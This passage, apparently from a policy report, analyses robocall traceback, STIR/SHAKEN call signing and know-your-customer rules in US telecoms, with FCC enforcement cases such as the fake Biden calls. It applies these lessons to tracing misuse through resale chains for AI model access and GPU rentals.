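The 24-hour period can start only during business hours. The rule treats a request that arrives at 6 p.m. on a Friday as arriving at 8 a.m. on Monday, so the answer is due on Tuesday morning. Each company also gets its own 24 hours. If all five companies in the call took the full time, a trace that began at 9 a.m. on a Monday could lawfully finish at 9 a.m. the following Monday, because the weekend doesn't count.

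Most traces seem to go faster than that. The ITG's director, Bercu (2025), told a Senate committee that the group now often finds illegal callers within hours. Adei and colleagues put the usual time at several hours or days. The ITG's figures for 2024 don't include an average, so it is hard to say how often a trace takes hours rather than days.

### What the traces find

The Industry Traceback Group (2025) reported these figures to the FCC for 2023 and 2024:

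| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Traces of suspected illegal robocalls | 3,737 | 3,606 |
| Traces of live scam calls | 607 | 1,408 |
| Average hops per robocall trace | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| Providers that appeared in traces | 699 | 714 |
| Providers that ignored three or more requests | 94 | 77 |
| Completed traces after which the provider warned or dropped the caller | 84% | 69% |
| Subpoenas and other legal demands to the ITG | 198 | 330 |

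The ITG traces about 300 robocalls a month in a country that receives millions of illegal ones, and Adei and colleagues consider this far from sufficient. But the ITG traces samples, and because one campaign often consists of hundreds of thousands or millions of near-identical calls, a single successful trace can identify the company putting all of them on the network. Sampling works much less well for live scams, in which a person calls a chosen victim with a prepared story, because there may be no other calls like it. Traces of live scams more than doubled in a year, so the ITG's small staff could become a constraint.

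These figures don't show what share of all traces reached the company where the call began, because the 69% in the table is a share of completed traces only. If 77 providers each ignored at least three requests, they ignored at least 231 in total. If each ignored request ended a different robocall trace, at least roughly 6% of robocall traces failed this way. The true figure is probably higher, because some of the 77 ignored far more than three requests and other providers ignored one or two.

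Some companies reply without helping. A growing number claim they can't find the call on their networks, which the ITG regards as a new way to obstruct a trace. Others turn out to be impostors registered under a real provider's name, or with a web address that resembles it. In about 7% of completed traces in 2024, the provider reported that someone had hacked its customer's phone system or account. These traces lead to a real business with real contact details, but the business didn't make the call.

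The share of traces that ended in another country fell from about half in 2020 to less than 10% in 2025, according to TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025*, a summary by a company that sells call-authentication software. But providers report their own country, and traces turned up 30 or more new providers in an average month, most of them registered as American. A foreign caller who sets up an American company on paper would count as domestic, which could account for part of the fall.

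Part of the move is real, because a SIM box has to be within reach of an American mobile network. A SIM box is a device that holds many mobile SIM cards and makes calls through them, so each call looks like an ordinary one from a mobile phone. The ITG traced 800 calls to suspected SIM boxes in 2024, though it was looking for them. Rupy (2026), a lawyer who helped develop the ITG, points out in *Prepared Testimony of Kevin Rupy* that the equipment gives police somebody to arrest in the United States. He also told Congress that a trace can stop illegal calls without further enforcement. The provider that finds the caller often closes the account, but the caller may open another one elsewhere.

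### The eight companies that did not answer

"Tracebacks only work if providers respond to traceback requests," the FCC wrote in May 2026. Its main sanction for companies that don't respond is to remove them from the Robocall Mitigation Database, which cuts off their calls. According to *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* (Keith, 2026), the FCC removed eight companies for this reason on 13 November 2026 and gave the rest of the industry two days to block them.

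According to a list that the FCC (2026) attached to an order in August 2026, the eight companies had ignored a total of 47 trace requests. All eight had promised in their register entries to answer such requests, six of them within 24 hours. One company, Advantage Investors, ignored 12 requests in eight days in February and March 2024. The FCC first warned the companies in September 2025 and gave them 14 days to respond. It issued the August order 11 months later, gave them another 14 days, and removed them from the register 11 weeks after the order. Advantage stayed in the register for more than 32 months after the first request it ignored.

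Advantage was still carrying suspicious calls during that time. In August 2025 the Anti-Robocall Multistate Litigation Task Force (2025), a group of state attorneys general, wrote to Advantage about at least 70 traces since January. In each of them, Advantage had accepted the call from a company that then failed to respond to the trace. Advantage had presumably named that company, since the trace continued past Advantage. So a carrier can answer every trace request on time and still be useless to an investigator if it buys its traffic from companies that never answer. The ITG has begun to hold carriers responsible when they name an impostor or an uncooperative company.

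Three of the eight companies, Summit Industries, Globe Tech Solutions and Alpha Stream, entered the register on the same day in April 2024, with consecutive file numbers. The FCC didn't link them in its order, and the timing may be a coincidence. But if one person registered all three, they had two spare companies ready in case the FCC removed one. The companies can't register again without the FCC's consent, but someone can avoid that requirement by registering under a new name.

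The eight were apparently not the first. *U.S.–ASEAN Regional Traceback Workshop* (2026), a web page for an event in Jakarta, describes the removal of SK Teleco in June 2026, after it ignored 16 requests, as the first shutdown under the 24-hour rule. If that is right, the rule was first used against an unresponsive company three years after its adoption.

### How the length of the chain matters

Suppose that every company answers 95% of the requests it receives and that one refusal has no connection with the next. A trace succeeds only if everyone answers, so the chances multiply. In Call five companies have to answer, and 0.95 multiplied by itself five times is about 0.77. Nearly a quarter of traces would fail, even though each company is quite reliable. The rates in this table are invented too:

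| Answers needed | Each company answers 99% | Each answers 95% | Each answers 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 90% | 64% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 33% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 11% |

If each hop had a 95% chance of being traced, the fall in average hops from 5.9 to 4.9 would have raised the success rate for the whole trace from about 74% to 78%.

In practice, large carriers near the victim have little reason to refuse a trace request, while a reseller that makes its money from scam calls has good reason to. If a chain has four carriers that each answer 99% of the time and a reseller that answers half the time, the trace succeeds in 48% of cases. Removing two of the four carriers would raise that only to 49%.

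This also limits how much an investigator gains by tracing more calls. If refusals were independent, tracing three calls from the same campaign by different routes would give a 99% chance that at least one trace succeeded. But if all three calls began at the same unresponsive reseller, the second and third traces would fail too. The investigator would still have the reseller's name from Carrier 1, which is enough to cut the reseller off.

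### Jäger, an automated trace over encrypted records

Adei and colleagues designed a system called Jäger to remove the manual work. They rejected two simpler designs. The first, a central database of all calls, would be quick to search, but it would reveal who phones whom and each carrier's business partners and traffic volumes. It would also attract intelligence agencies and police who wanted to search it in bulk. In the second, each carrier's own computers would answer requests automatically, but a dishonest carrier could give a false answer.

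In Jäger, each carrier uses its billing system to make a record of every call, naming the companies before and after it in the call's path. The carrier encrypts the record and sends it to a shared store under a scrambled label derived from the two phone numbers and the time. Making a label requires a secret key, so someone who stole the stored records couldn't find the phone numbers by trying every possible one. A traceback authority holds this key and helps the carriers make labels, but the protocol keeps the authority from learning the numbers.

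An investigator who has the numbers and time of a suspicious call asks the authority to sign those details. The signature works as the decryption key for that call's records only, a method called witness encryption. The authority can also limit how many signatures it issues, so even an authorised user can't decrypt every record in the store.

Each carrier signs the records it submits to the store with a group signature, which proves that a member of the group signed without revealing which one. If a record turns out to be false, the group's manager can identify the signer. The protocols have a security proof in a standard mathematical framework, and the system is intended to prevent any single dishonest participant from breaking its protections.

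The Jäger prototype traces a call in a few seconds. Computing and bandwidth costs are low for each call, and the total grows in proportion to the number of calls, so a small carrier would pay little. Jäger needs no changes to the telephone network itself.

A larger advantage may be that the chance of identifying Carrier 1 no longer falls with each carrier added to the chain. The investigator gets every available record of the call at once, so can identify Carrier 1 even if Carrier 3 has submitted no record. A record from either Carrier 1 or Carrier 2 is enough. If each independently submits one 95% of the time, the chance of identifying Carrier 1 is 99.75%, even in a chain of ten carriers.

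Jäger identifies the network where a call began, but that network still has to identify its customer. In Call, the investigator would get the fraudster's false name sooner but still wouldn't know the real one. If Carrier 1 refused to name the reseller, the investigator would learn no more than from a manual trace. Jäger also cannot determine whether a call was illegal.

No carrier is publicly known to have deployed it. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025), which describes another way for carriers to share call data, still refers to it as a proposal. Carriers have little reason to volunteer records of all their calls, almost all of which are legitimate. Adei and colleagues expect that the threat of prosecution could make carriers take part honestly, but the FCC would first have to require participation.

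### The same trace in Prompt and GPU

A trace requires a record at each hop and a detail that identifies the matching record at the next hop. Resale chains for AI have both, at least in theory.

| Company or person asked | Likely records | What would match them | Next name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: model developer | Account, time, full request, internet address | The suspicious request itself | The account holder; the relay's server |
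| Prompt: account holder | Messages or a payment from the sale | The account | Whoever bought the account |
| Prompt: relay | User's login and payment; account used; perhaps the request | Account, time and text | The user |
| GPU: data-centre operator | Contract, machines, dates, login addresses | Machines and dates | The broker |
| GPU: broker | Contract, payment | Dates and number of chips | The renting company, or its front |

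Matching would be easier in Prompt than in Call. Hundreds of people may phone the same bank in a minute, but two users rarely send a model the same long request. The relay may well have kept the text too, since China's Ministry of State Security has warned about relays that store user data. The trace stops at the relay because it sells concealment and won't answer, and an American developer can't subpoena a business in China. Closing the relay's account is a much weaker threat than removal from the FCC's register, because the relay can buy another account within hours. If the relay bought its access from another relay, the developer would need answers from both.

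The developer might do better to trace the request through its internet address than through the account holder, who never handled it. The address leads to a hosting company, which has a contract with whoever rents the server. That customer may also have given a false name, but the hosting company can shut the server down.

A trace would work better with OpenRouter. Its logs of the time, the model and the amount of text should usually be enough to pick out one request. It also depends on its suppliers' goodwill, so it has reason to answer their questions. The trace could still end at a cryptocurrency wallet without identifying the user.

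Finding where to start the trace is harder. The victim of a scam call can start with their phone company, which has a record of the call, but a phishing email written by a model doesn't show which model produced it or through which account. Unless the developer notices the request to write the email, nobody knows whom to ask first. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) suggests a remedy for one such case, in which AI agents make scam calls. Each agent would give the phone service an identifier, which the service would store with the call record. Police could then trace the call to the company running the agent and use that company's logs to find the user. But if a relay had bought the account the agent ran on, the identifier could lead to the stranger who registered the account.

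Tracing a GPU rental is just as difficult at the start, since a finished model carries no mark of the machines that trained it. An investigator would need a tip, or an operator that noticed something odd about the rental. After that, only two answers are needed to reach the renting company, so if each has a 95% chance of being obtained, the trace has about a 90% chance of succeeding. Contracts and invoices are also generally kept longer than call records, and speed matters less during a two-month rental. The operator can enforce a deadline without a regulator by writing a 24-hour limit into the broker's contract and switching off the machines if the broker misses it.

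## Vouching for the caller with signed calls

Many calls now carry a digital signature identifying the company that put them on the network, which could let an investigator skip most of a trace. The signatures are part of a system called STIR/SHAKEN, which US rules have required most voice providers to use on their internet-based networks since June 2021. The carrier that puts a call on the network signs it and adds an attestation, a grade of A, B or C. The grade indicates how much the carrier claims to know about its direct customer and about that customer's right to use the displayed number.

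Attestation is different from identification. In Call, the signature would name Carrier 1 but not the reseller or the fraudster. The FCC acknowledged in October 2025 that call authentication often doesn't show people who is calling.

### What the carrier signs

Carrier 1 makes a short record containing the caller's number, the number dialled, the time and the grade. It signs the record with a private key that only it should hold, then attaches the signed record and the web address of its certificate to the message that sets up the call. Carrier 4 fetches the certificate and uses the public key in it to check the signature. If another company has altered the caller's number, the check will reveal a mismatch. Including the time and the number dialled stops anyone from copying a valid signature onto a different call. Carrier 4 can then use the grade, along with other evidence, to decide whether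 to block the call or label it as spam.

An industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), decides who may sign calls. Its administrator, iconectiv, vets each provider and issues it a token, which the provider uses to get certificates from one of 11 approved certification authorities. The certificates expire, and the provider needs a valid token to renew them. More than 1,900 providers had joined by the end of 2025, and the smallest pay $450 a year, according to STI-GA (2026).

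Carrier 4 can therefore confirm that Carrier 1 chose the grade, but it can't check whether Carrier 1 had good grounds for it. Losing a token would be a serious penalty for false grades, but the revocations that STI-GA counted in 2025 had other causes. Ninety-nine providers hadn't paid their fees, 99 hadn't supplied revenue data, and seven had been removed from the Robocall Mitigation Database.

### The three grades in Call

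The industry standard sets three conditions for an A, and a B drops the last of them.

| Grade | The signing carrier put the call on the network | It can identify its direct customer | It has verified the customer's link to the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, "full" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B, "partial" | Yes | Yes | No |
| C, "gateway" | Not necessarily | No relationship with the caller | No |

A C typically comes from a gateway provider passing on a foreign call. The standard also allows a C when a carrier can't meet the conditions for the other grades. A B or a C means that the signer can't vouch for the number, which may still be genuine.

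Under the standard, a reseller counts as a customer. Carrier 1 can identify the reseller, so it meets the second condition without knowing that the fraudster exists. Because the reseller got its number from another company, Carrier 1 should give the call a B unless it has separate evidence about the number.

If Carrier 1 had also supplied the number, it could have given the call an A, because the standard accepts a block of numbers assigned to a wholesale customer as a verified link. The call would have met all three conditions, and the fraudster would still have been anonymous. Consumer groups, including the NCLC (2026), make a related point about callers who "rent" real numbers for a short time. The Sumco Panama group bought its numbers, so a carrier that had both supplied them and placed the calls could correctly have given those calls an A.

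### Signatures that disappear on the way

A signature travels in a type of message that only internet-based networks use. If Carrier 2 runs older equipment, the signature is lost there, and Carrier 3 can't restore it. Carrier 3 can add its own signature, but only with a C, because the call didn't start on its network.

Among providers that use TransNexus' software, the share of calls that arrived signed fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38.0% a year later, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025). The number of companies authorised to sign reached a record that same month, so a lack of signers can't explain the fall. By August 2026 the share had recovered to 54.8%, the highest so far, but nearly half of calls still arrived unsigned, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026).

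The gap is much wider among small companies. In 2025, 85% of traffic between the largest US carriers was signed, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones, according to GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report*. Small VoIP providers like the reseller in Call therefore probably depend on the smaller carriers, whose traffic is least often signed.

TransNexus attributes the missing signatures to older networks and suspects that some providers use those networks deliberately to hide their identity. Trade groups have told the FCC that scammers do the same. But a carrier that sends calls by the cheapest route can lose signatures unintentionally, and Carrier 4 would receive an unsigned call either way.

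When a signature does arrive, an investigator can go from Carrier 4 straight to Carrier 1, so three companies have to answer instead of five. If each answers 95% of the time, the chance of reaching the reseller's customer record rises from 77% to 86%.

### How much an A is worth

According to TransNexus, the ten signers with the highest proportion of robocalls gave an A to 89.4% of the calls they signed in September 2025, compared with roughly 70% across all signers. These figures cover all signed calls, including lawful ones, so they don't measure the share of robocalls that carried an A.

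The figure also swings from month to month. It was 63.8% in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from April 2026* (2026), 98.6% in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026) and 71% in August. The group has only ten companies, and its membership can change whenever TransNexus recalculates the ranking.

Calls from invalid numbers are better evidence of misuse, because nobody can have a right to a number that doesn't exist, so an A on such a call is always wrong. Transaction Network Services, which analyses calls for carriers, told the FCC that in the first half of 2025 certain top-tier carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while other carriers did so for 57% of theirs. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that falsely displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had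 an A or a B. That result is harder to interpret, because a B doesn't certify the caller's right to the number and may sometimes have been correct.

A low grade can also be misleading, because a carrier that gives a C to its own customer's calls implies that they came from somewhere else. According to TransNexus, the ten most prolific robocall signers gave a C to 27% of their calls in August 2026, and 69% of the calls graded C were robocalls.

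Calls with higher grades were still less likely to be robocalls. In the same month, robocalls made up 1.6% of calls graded A, 3.8% of those graded B and 7.8% of those graded C. But A is so common that these percentages imply about 39% of robocalls with a grade were graded A, so a carrier that trusted every A would let many robocalls through.

### The fake Biden calls

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, voters received 9,581 calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. The caller ID showed a number belonging to the household of a former state party chair, who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. Neither the former chair nor their spouse was involved in the calls.

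Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had ordered the calls from Voice Broadcasting, which used the services and equipment of Life Corporation, a company with the same owners. Life's supplier, Lingo Telecom, put 3,978 of the calls on the public network and gave every one an A, according to the FCC's *Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024), a notice proposing a fine.

Lingo had not supplied the number. It relied on a one-page form it had written, dated July 2021, on which Life certified that it would identify its customers and had verified their numbers. Lingo did nothing to check the number in these calls. In February 2024 it told the FCC that a switch had applied the A "inadvertently", but in March it said instead that the number had been verified through its contract with Life.

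According to the FCC's consent decree, *Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024), Lingo also relied on its past research into Life and on Life's traffic during its 16 years as a customer. Those may have been good reasons to trust Life, but Lingo learned nothing from them about Kramer or the number he chose.

The FCC argued that proper customer checks would probably have exposed the hoax. That depends on what the checks covered. More research into Life might only have confirmed that it was an established company, but Life would have found it hard to prove that it had the right to use this number. Even without that proof, Lingo could have carried the calls with a B attestation. The other 5,603 calls reached voters without going through Lingo.

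Investigators found the source through company records. The Industry Traceback Group had traced calls to Lingo by 31 January, and Lingo named Life. On 7 February Life answered a subpoena and named Voice Broadcasting and Kramer, who later admitted responsibility. The A attestation on the calls had marked the number as trustworthy to voters' phone companies, but it contained no information about Kramer.

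The FCC proposed fining Lingo $2 million, or $1,000 for each of 2,000 calls it had verified. Shortly before the FCC published the proposal, Lingo disclosed that it had given an A to 13,235 of Life's calls displaying the same number. The FCC had no time to check this figure, so it left it out of the calculation. In August 2024 Lingo admitted the main facts and settled for $1 million. It also agreed to give an A only when it had supplied the caller's number itself, according to Telecompetitor. New Hampshire separately charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, and a jury acquitted him in June 2025.

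### Letting the reseller choose the grade

In May 2026 the FCC proposed to write the three grades into its own rules and to reject general promises like the one on Life's form as proof of a customer's right to a number. A carrier would have to show that it had assigned the number itself or that the customer held a delegate certificate, a digital document from the company that assigned the number. The FCC would also prohibit carriers from deliberately giving calls grades that are too high or too low, and from selling better grades to customers who buy extra services.

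On 20 May, the FCC adopted a request for comments on these measures, according to Wiley's *FCC Proposes Significant Expansion of Know-Your-Upstream Provider and STIR/SHAKEN Requirements* (2026), though some accounts say it adopted the measures themselves. In September, 49 attorneys general were still urging the FCC to strengthen the vetting rules that the request covers, according to Eastwood's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Pushing Federal Government to Strengthen* (2026).

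The biggest change for resale is that the provider serving the end user would choose the grade. The FCC reasons that the company closest to the caller knows the most about them. In Call, the reseller would choose A, B or C, and Carrier 1 would have to sign the call with that grade. Resellers that don't control network equipment currently don't have to take part in STIR/SHAKEN.

That company may also have the most to gain from a false grade. A reseller that profits from scam calls would presumably give them all an A. The FCC recognises that Carrier 1 might have to sign an A without knowing whether the caller had any right to the number, and it asks whether Carrier 1 should keep the final decision.

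One option is for each reseller to get its own token and certificate, so that its name appears in the signature. Carriers could then track how many robocalls each reseller vouches for, and STI-GA could revoke the token of any that persistently vouched for them. The FCC knows of no obstacle to this, but INCOMPAS argued in 2023 that many providers might struggle to get the company code that a token requires. The FCC asks how the system would work when there are several resellers between the end user and Carrier 1, since the reseller choosing the grade may have no contract with the carrier that signs.

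Even if everyone followed the proposed rules, the call in the example might still get an A. The reseller bought its number legitimately, so the provider of record could issue a genuine delegate certificate. The fraudster would then only have to pass the reseller's customer check, and has already done so with a false company name.

Other proposals are meant to keep calls from losing their signatures. Providers would not be allowed to deliberately route calls over an older network when an internet-based route was available. Most carriers would have to block unsigned calls, except emergency calls, that arrived over an internet connection, and sign calls that arrived from older networks. The FCC worries that dishonest providers might respond by giving up internet connections altogether.

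### User identifiers in requests to AI models

A call signature has a field for an origination identifier, a code the signing carrier can use to label a customer or group of customers without naming them. The FCC has asked whether to standardise the identifier. Some model developers offer a similar field in their APIs.

OpenAI's field is `safety_identifier`, which began to replace an older field, `user`, in 2025. Anthropic's is `metadata.user_id`. OpenRouter accepts a `user` field from businesses that build on its service. In each case, the company sending the request fills in the field and can leave it empty. OpenAI and Anthropic both recommend a scrambled code instead of a name or email address, so they can recognise a returning user without learning who it is.

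Suppose a homework app has 5,000 users and attaches a different code to each user's requests to an AI model. If one code keeps appearing on requests for malicious software, the model's developer can report it to the app's operator, who can look up the student and close that account. Without the codes, the developer might have to cut off the whole app.

| | Signed call | Request with a user identifier |
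|---|---|---|
| What it carries | The caller's number, the signing carrier's name and a grade | A code for one user |
| Who fills it in | The carrier that puts the call on the network | The company that holds the API account |
| What the recipient can check | Who signed, and whether anyone altered the number | Which account sent the code |
| What the recipient can't check | Whether the grade is deserved | Whether the code belongs to one real person |

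A dishonest reseller can falsify the code because the developer has no independent record of the reseller's users. A relay with 40 customers on one account could label all their requests with a single code, so that they seem to come from one busy programmer. A company copying a model could spread its requests over 2,000 invented codes to look like a popular app. If the developer blocked a code, the sender could make up another.

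A digital signature would not solve this, because the API key already shows which account sent the request. The developer could ask the reseller to certify that every code stands for a verified user, but a relay could certify this as easily as Life did.

The developer can at least compare the codes with the traffic. If requests under a single code arrive in four languages at all hours, several people are probably sharing it. If nearly identical prompts arrive under two thousand codes, those codes probably belong to one customer.

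## The duty to know the next company in the chain

A signature or a user code is only as reliable as the company that supplies it, so US rules also require telephone companies to vet the people and firms they deal with. Under the know-your-customer (KYC) rule, the provider that serves the caller must take "affirmative, effective measures" to keep new and renewing customers from making illegal calls. Under the know-your-upstream-provider (KYUP) rule, each later carrier must take reasonable steps to ensure that the companies handing it calls are not using it to carry "a high volume of illegal traffic".

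Neither rule requires a company to know its customer's customer. In Call, such a duty would require Carrier 1 to identify the fraudster as well as vet the reseller, and the reseller would have to hand over its customer list.

### How one-hop duties are meant to reach the caller

If the reseller lets the fraudster in, Carrier 1 should notice the illegal calls and cut the reseller off. If Carrier 1 prefers to keep the revenue, Carrier 2 should cut off Carrier 1, and so on towards the victim. The arrangement can still work when a company is dishonest, as long as the next one is honest and acts. It fails if every carrier on the route is willing to carry the calls, or if a company that loses its connection can easily get another.

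Tracing the call requires answers from five companies, but a single carrier can stop the calls by refusing them. However, a refusal does more damage the further the carrier is from the caller. If Carrier 1 cuts off the reseller, only the reseller's customers lose service. If Carrier 2 has to cut off Carrier 1, every reseller that depends on Carrier 1 must find another route, so Carrier 2 has a legitimate reason to hesitate.

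The companies in this chain don't pass customers' names to one another, so even if they all complied, an investigator would still need a trace to find the reseller's file on the fraudster.

The current rule may also miss a reseller that buys from one company and sells to another. It covers companies from which a carrier "directly receives traffic", and a middle reseller without equipment may never carry the calls. In May 2026 the FCC proposed to extend the duty explicitly to these middle resellers, which would have to vet the resellers they sell to.

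### The Telnyx case

The FCC has never listed the checks that satisfy either rule. It told providers they could comply with the KYC rule in a number of ways, as long as their measures kept illegal callers out. A provider could therefore learn that its checks were inadequate only after an illegal caller had got past them.

In February 2025, the FCC proposed to fine Telnyx, a VoIP provider, $4,492,500 for allegedly accepting two new customers' names and addresses without checking them properly. A year earlier, the customers had used Telnyx to place 1,797 calls with a recorded message supposedly from an FCC "Fraud Prevention Team", which does not exist. Some of the calls reached FCC staff. Telnyx denied breaking the FCC's rule on checking customers. A company can contest a proposed fine before the FCC decides whether to impose it.

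The proposed fine came to $2,500 a call. The FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), the KYC proposal of 30 April 2026, would make that amount the standard starting point. The FCC prefers a fine per call to a fine per customer, which would be the same whether the customer made ten illegal calls or ten million. At $2,500 a call, the fine for the 5.19 billion Sumco Panama calls would have been about $13 trillion, so in large cases the fine would depend on how many calls the FCC chose to verify.

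### What the FCC proposed in April and May 2026

The FCC's April proposal deals with subscribers, and a longer proposal adopted on 20 May deals with the companies that hand over calls. Many items in the April column are questions on which the FCC wants comments.

| | KYC proposal, April | KYUP proposal, May |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Name, physical address, government ID number and a second phone number; for high-volume callers, also the purpose of the calls and the IP address | Current and former business names, physical address, bank details, everyone who owns 10% or more, leaders' identity documents, past investigations, and whether another provider has refused service |
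| Verification | Copies of ID; for high-volume callers, company records and evidence of a real business | Working phone numbers and email, a conversation with an owner or leader, and research into the address, website and people |
| Monitoring | New checks when traffic changes, or at fixed intervals | Continuing analysis of calls, and regular checks for FCC sanctions |
| Action | Possibly no service until the checks are complete | Refuse or cut off a company that is probably not genuine or is likely to send illegal calls |
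| Records | Kept for four years after the customer leaves | Kept for at least four years |
| Liability | $2,500 per illegal call | FCC asks whether to hold carriers liable for what they should have known |

Under the April proposal, the fraudster in Call would have to provide a government ID number as well as a company name. If the fraudster wanted to make thousands of calls a day, the reseller would also have to ask for the company's formation papers and proof that it was in good standing. Someone who had registered a real company could supply both. The FCC therefore lists warning signs that warrant a closer look, such as a virtual office, a newly created website or payment in cryptocurrency.

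The Cloud Communications Alliance asked the FCC to let a provider rely on checks that another company had already done, which would save much repeated work in resale. The FCC declined for now because it thought this "KYC portability" could become a loophole. The fake Biden calls show the risk, since Lingo relied on Life's assurance that it had checked its own customers.

The May proposal would drop the words "high volume" from the KYUP rule, so carriers would have to take effective measures against any illegal calls from the companies they serve. A carrier would check a company before signing or renewing a contract, and again whenever it learned something worrying. It would have six months after the rules took effect to review the companies it already served. Before cutting off a company, it would have to explain why and give five business days' notice. The FCC would not hold carriers liable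 under its own rules for reasonable refusals, but it worries that a carrier could use the duty as an excuse to drop a competitor.

Under one part of the proposal, a carrier would have to cut off a provider if it learned that the provider had no system for making its own customers obey the law on illegal calls. The carrier would be checking the provider's procedures and would still not learn the customers' names. The 2024 proposal for American cloud providers treated foreign resellers in much the same way.

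The FCC admits that it is asking for more information about carriers than about subscribers, mainly because there are far fewer carriers. In April 2026 the Robocall Mitigation Database held filings from 10,872 providers, while Americans had 471 million retail phone connections in June 2024, or about 43,000 per provider. A provider may connect to several carriers, each of which would have to check it, but even with ten carriers per provider there would be only about 109,000 relationships to review. The FCC also expects a phone company to answer questions more readily than a household would, because the company's calls won't go through if it doesn't.

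Both measures were still proposals in July 2026. The November vote on Chinese companies' access to numbers, described in *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026), was separate from these proposals. The proposed KYUP duties would take effect at least 12 months after a final rule is published, so the present rule would stay in force until late 2027 even if the new one were adopted quickly.

Britain has a similar problem with bulk text messages. A business that sends appointment reminders usually pays a messaging company to deliver them, and that company may pay another to pass them to a mobile network. In late 2025 Ofcom proposed binding rules that, like the FCC's proposal, would put duties on several companies along the chain. Both the mobile operators and these intermediaries would have to check the businesses they serve.

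### Why carriers keep accepting the calls

A carrier that cuts off a bad reseller loses a paying customer. Numeracle, a company that verifies callers' identities, told the FCC that carriers are paid for "traffic volume, not traffic integrity" and can't be trusted to do the checks themselves. Numeracle sells an alternative, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the FCC also believes that some carriers skip even basic vetting because they want the revenue.

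The National Consumer Law Center told the FCC that other carriers had learned from repeated traces of SK Teleco's role in scam calls and kept accepting its traffic. The know-your-upstream-provider (KYUP) rule was already in force. The calls could still get through until the FCC's *Final Determination Order and Removal Order* (2026) required every carrier that received traffic directly from SK Teleco to block it.

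A small number of companies may be responsible for most illegal calls. In December 2025 David Frankel, head of the conference-calling company ZipDX, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls his company had analysed, and 45 carriers for 90%. Twenty-five carriers is about 0.2% of the providers in the database. The FCC cites these figures as evidence that the bad providers can be identified and that other carriers are failing to act against them.

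The figures describe the calls that ZipDX analysed, which may not be typical of all illegal calls. A carrier can also rank high because it is large. If 1% of a huge wholesaler's calls are illegal, it may carry more illegal calls than a small company whose calls are all illegal. Cutting off the small company would be reasonable, but the wholesaler needs to find and drop the resellers responsible. Ranking carriers by the share of their calls that are illegal would separate these two cases better than ranking them by the number of illegal calls.

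In September 2026 the FCC proposed a scorecard to measure how well providers deal with illegal calls (Keith, 2026, *FCC Proposes Robocall Scorecard to Measure Provider Performance*). If carriers could see one another's scores, they would find it harder to claim they hadn't known about a bad customer.

### Removal from the Robocall Mitigation Database

When carriers don't act, the FCC can order the carriers next in line to block a company's calls, starting 30 days after the order. It can also remove the company from the Robocall Mitigation Database, which cuts it off within days.

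The database opened in April 2021. Each provider files its contact details, a plan for preventing illegal calls and a statement about whether it signs its calls. An officer swears that the information is true, and the FCC has set a base penalty of $10,000 for a false filing. A listing isn't evidence that anyone has vetted the company.

In December 2024 the FCC told 2,411 providers to correct defective filings or explain why they should stay in the database. According to an FCC announcement, the agency removed 185 of them on 6 August 2025, all of which had appeared in traces as the source of a suspicious call, the company that brought it into the country, or a company that didn't respond. On 25 August it removed 1,203 more, whose filings were still defective. Mondaq's *FCC's Enforcement Bureau Removes an Additional 1203 Non-Compliant Voice Service Providers* reports that some of these were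 apparently on the list by mistake. A company listed by mistake would need consent from two FCC bureaus before filing again, which Mondaq calls a long and laborious process.

Between January 2025 and November 2026, the FCC removed more than 1,400 companies, according to Keith. The two groups from August 2025 account for 1,388 of them, so most of the companies were removed because they didn't fix their paperwork. Some may have been defunct, and the total doesn't show how many were sources of illegal calls.

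Removing a company for what it does on the network takes longer. The case against Digital Solutions, a Denver provider, began with 51 recorded calls made between May and July 2025 without the recipients' consent. Some told people they had prequalified for a loan. Digital Solutions cooperated with the trace, confirmed that it had originated the calls and named three customers as their source.

On 2 April 2026 the FCC ordered Digital Solutions to investigate, block similar calls and report back within 14 days. The company replied on 5 May that it had got rid of the customers "a long time ago" and that there had been no such calls since 12 August 2025. According to the FCC's *Initial Determination Order and Order to Show Cause* (2026), issued on 29 June, the reply didn't include the results of an investigation or a plan to block similar calls. It also didn't explain why ten other calls had carried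 no signature, even though the company had sworn that it signed every call. In October the FCC ordered carriers to block Digital Solutions (Keith, *FCC Orders Providers to Block Digital Solutions Over Robocall Violations*, 2026).

The FCC cut the company off about 17 months after the first of the 51 calls. If the company's account was true, it had dropped the three customers more than a year before the cutoff, and they could have moved to another provider in the meantime. The FCC couldn't confirm the account because the company had sent only a short email. So the order may have removed either a persistent source of illegal calls or a careless company that had already solved its problem but wouldn't document it.

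### Coming back under a new name

ACA International, a trade group for debt collectors, told the FCC that sanctioned companies reappear as new ones. In January 2026 the Industry Traceback Group reported groups of providers that seemed to be the same business under several names. The FCC is also looking into whether some people set up dummy filings in advance, so that a bad provider can start sending calls as soon as it needs a new identity.

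According to the FCC, the database has grown since the mass removals of 2025, from 10,872 filings in April 2026 to more than 11,000 in July. This is weak evidence of re-entry, because other companies also had reasons to file. In February, for example, the FCC reminded mobile virtual network operators that they had to be in the database.

People also want a listing for other purposes. In June 2026 the FCC's *Order to Show Cause* accused Mexico IP Phone of deliberately renewing an incomplete filing as part of an apparent scheme to obtain phone numbers directly. *FCC Bans Mexico IP Phone after Robocall Violations* (D'Attaray, 2026) reports that the FCC removed the company on 16 October.

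The FCC expects its KYUP proposal to make re-entry less profitable by raising the cost of looking legitimate. Suppose that a new company costs $2,000 to set up and makes $500 a day from illegal calls:

| Time until carriers cut the company off | Profit after set-up costs |
|---|---|
| 17 months, as with Digital Solutions | About $256,000 |
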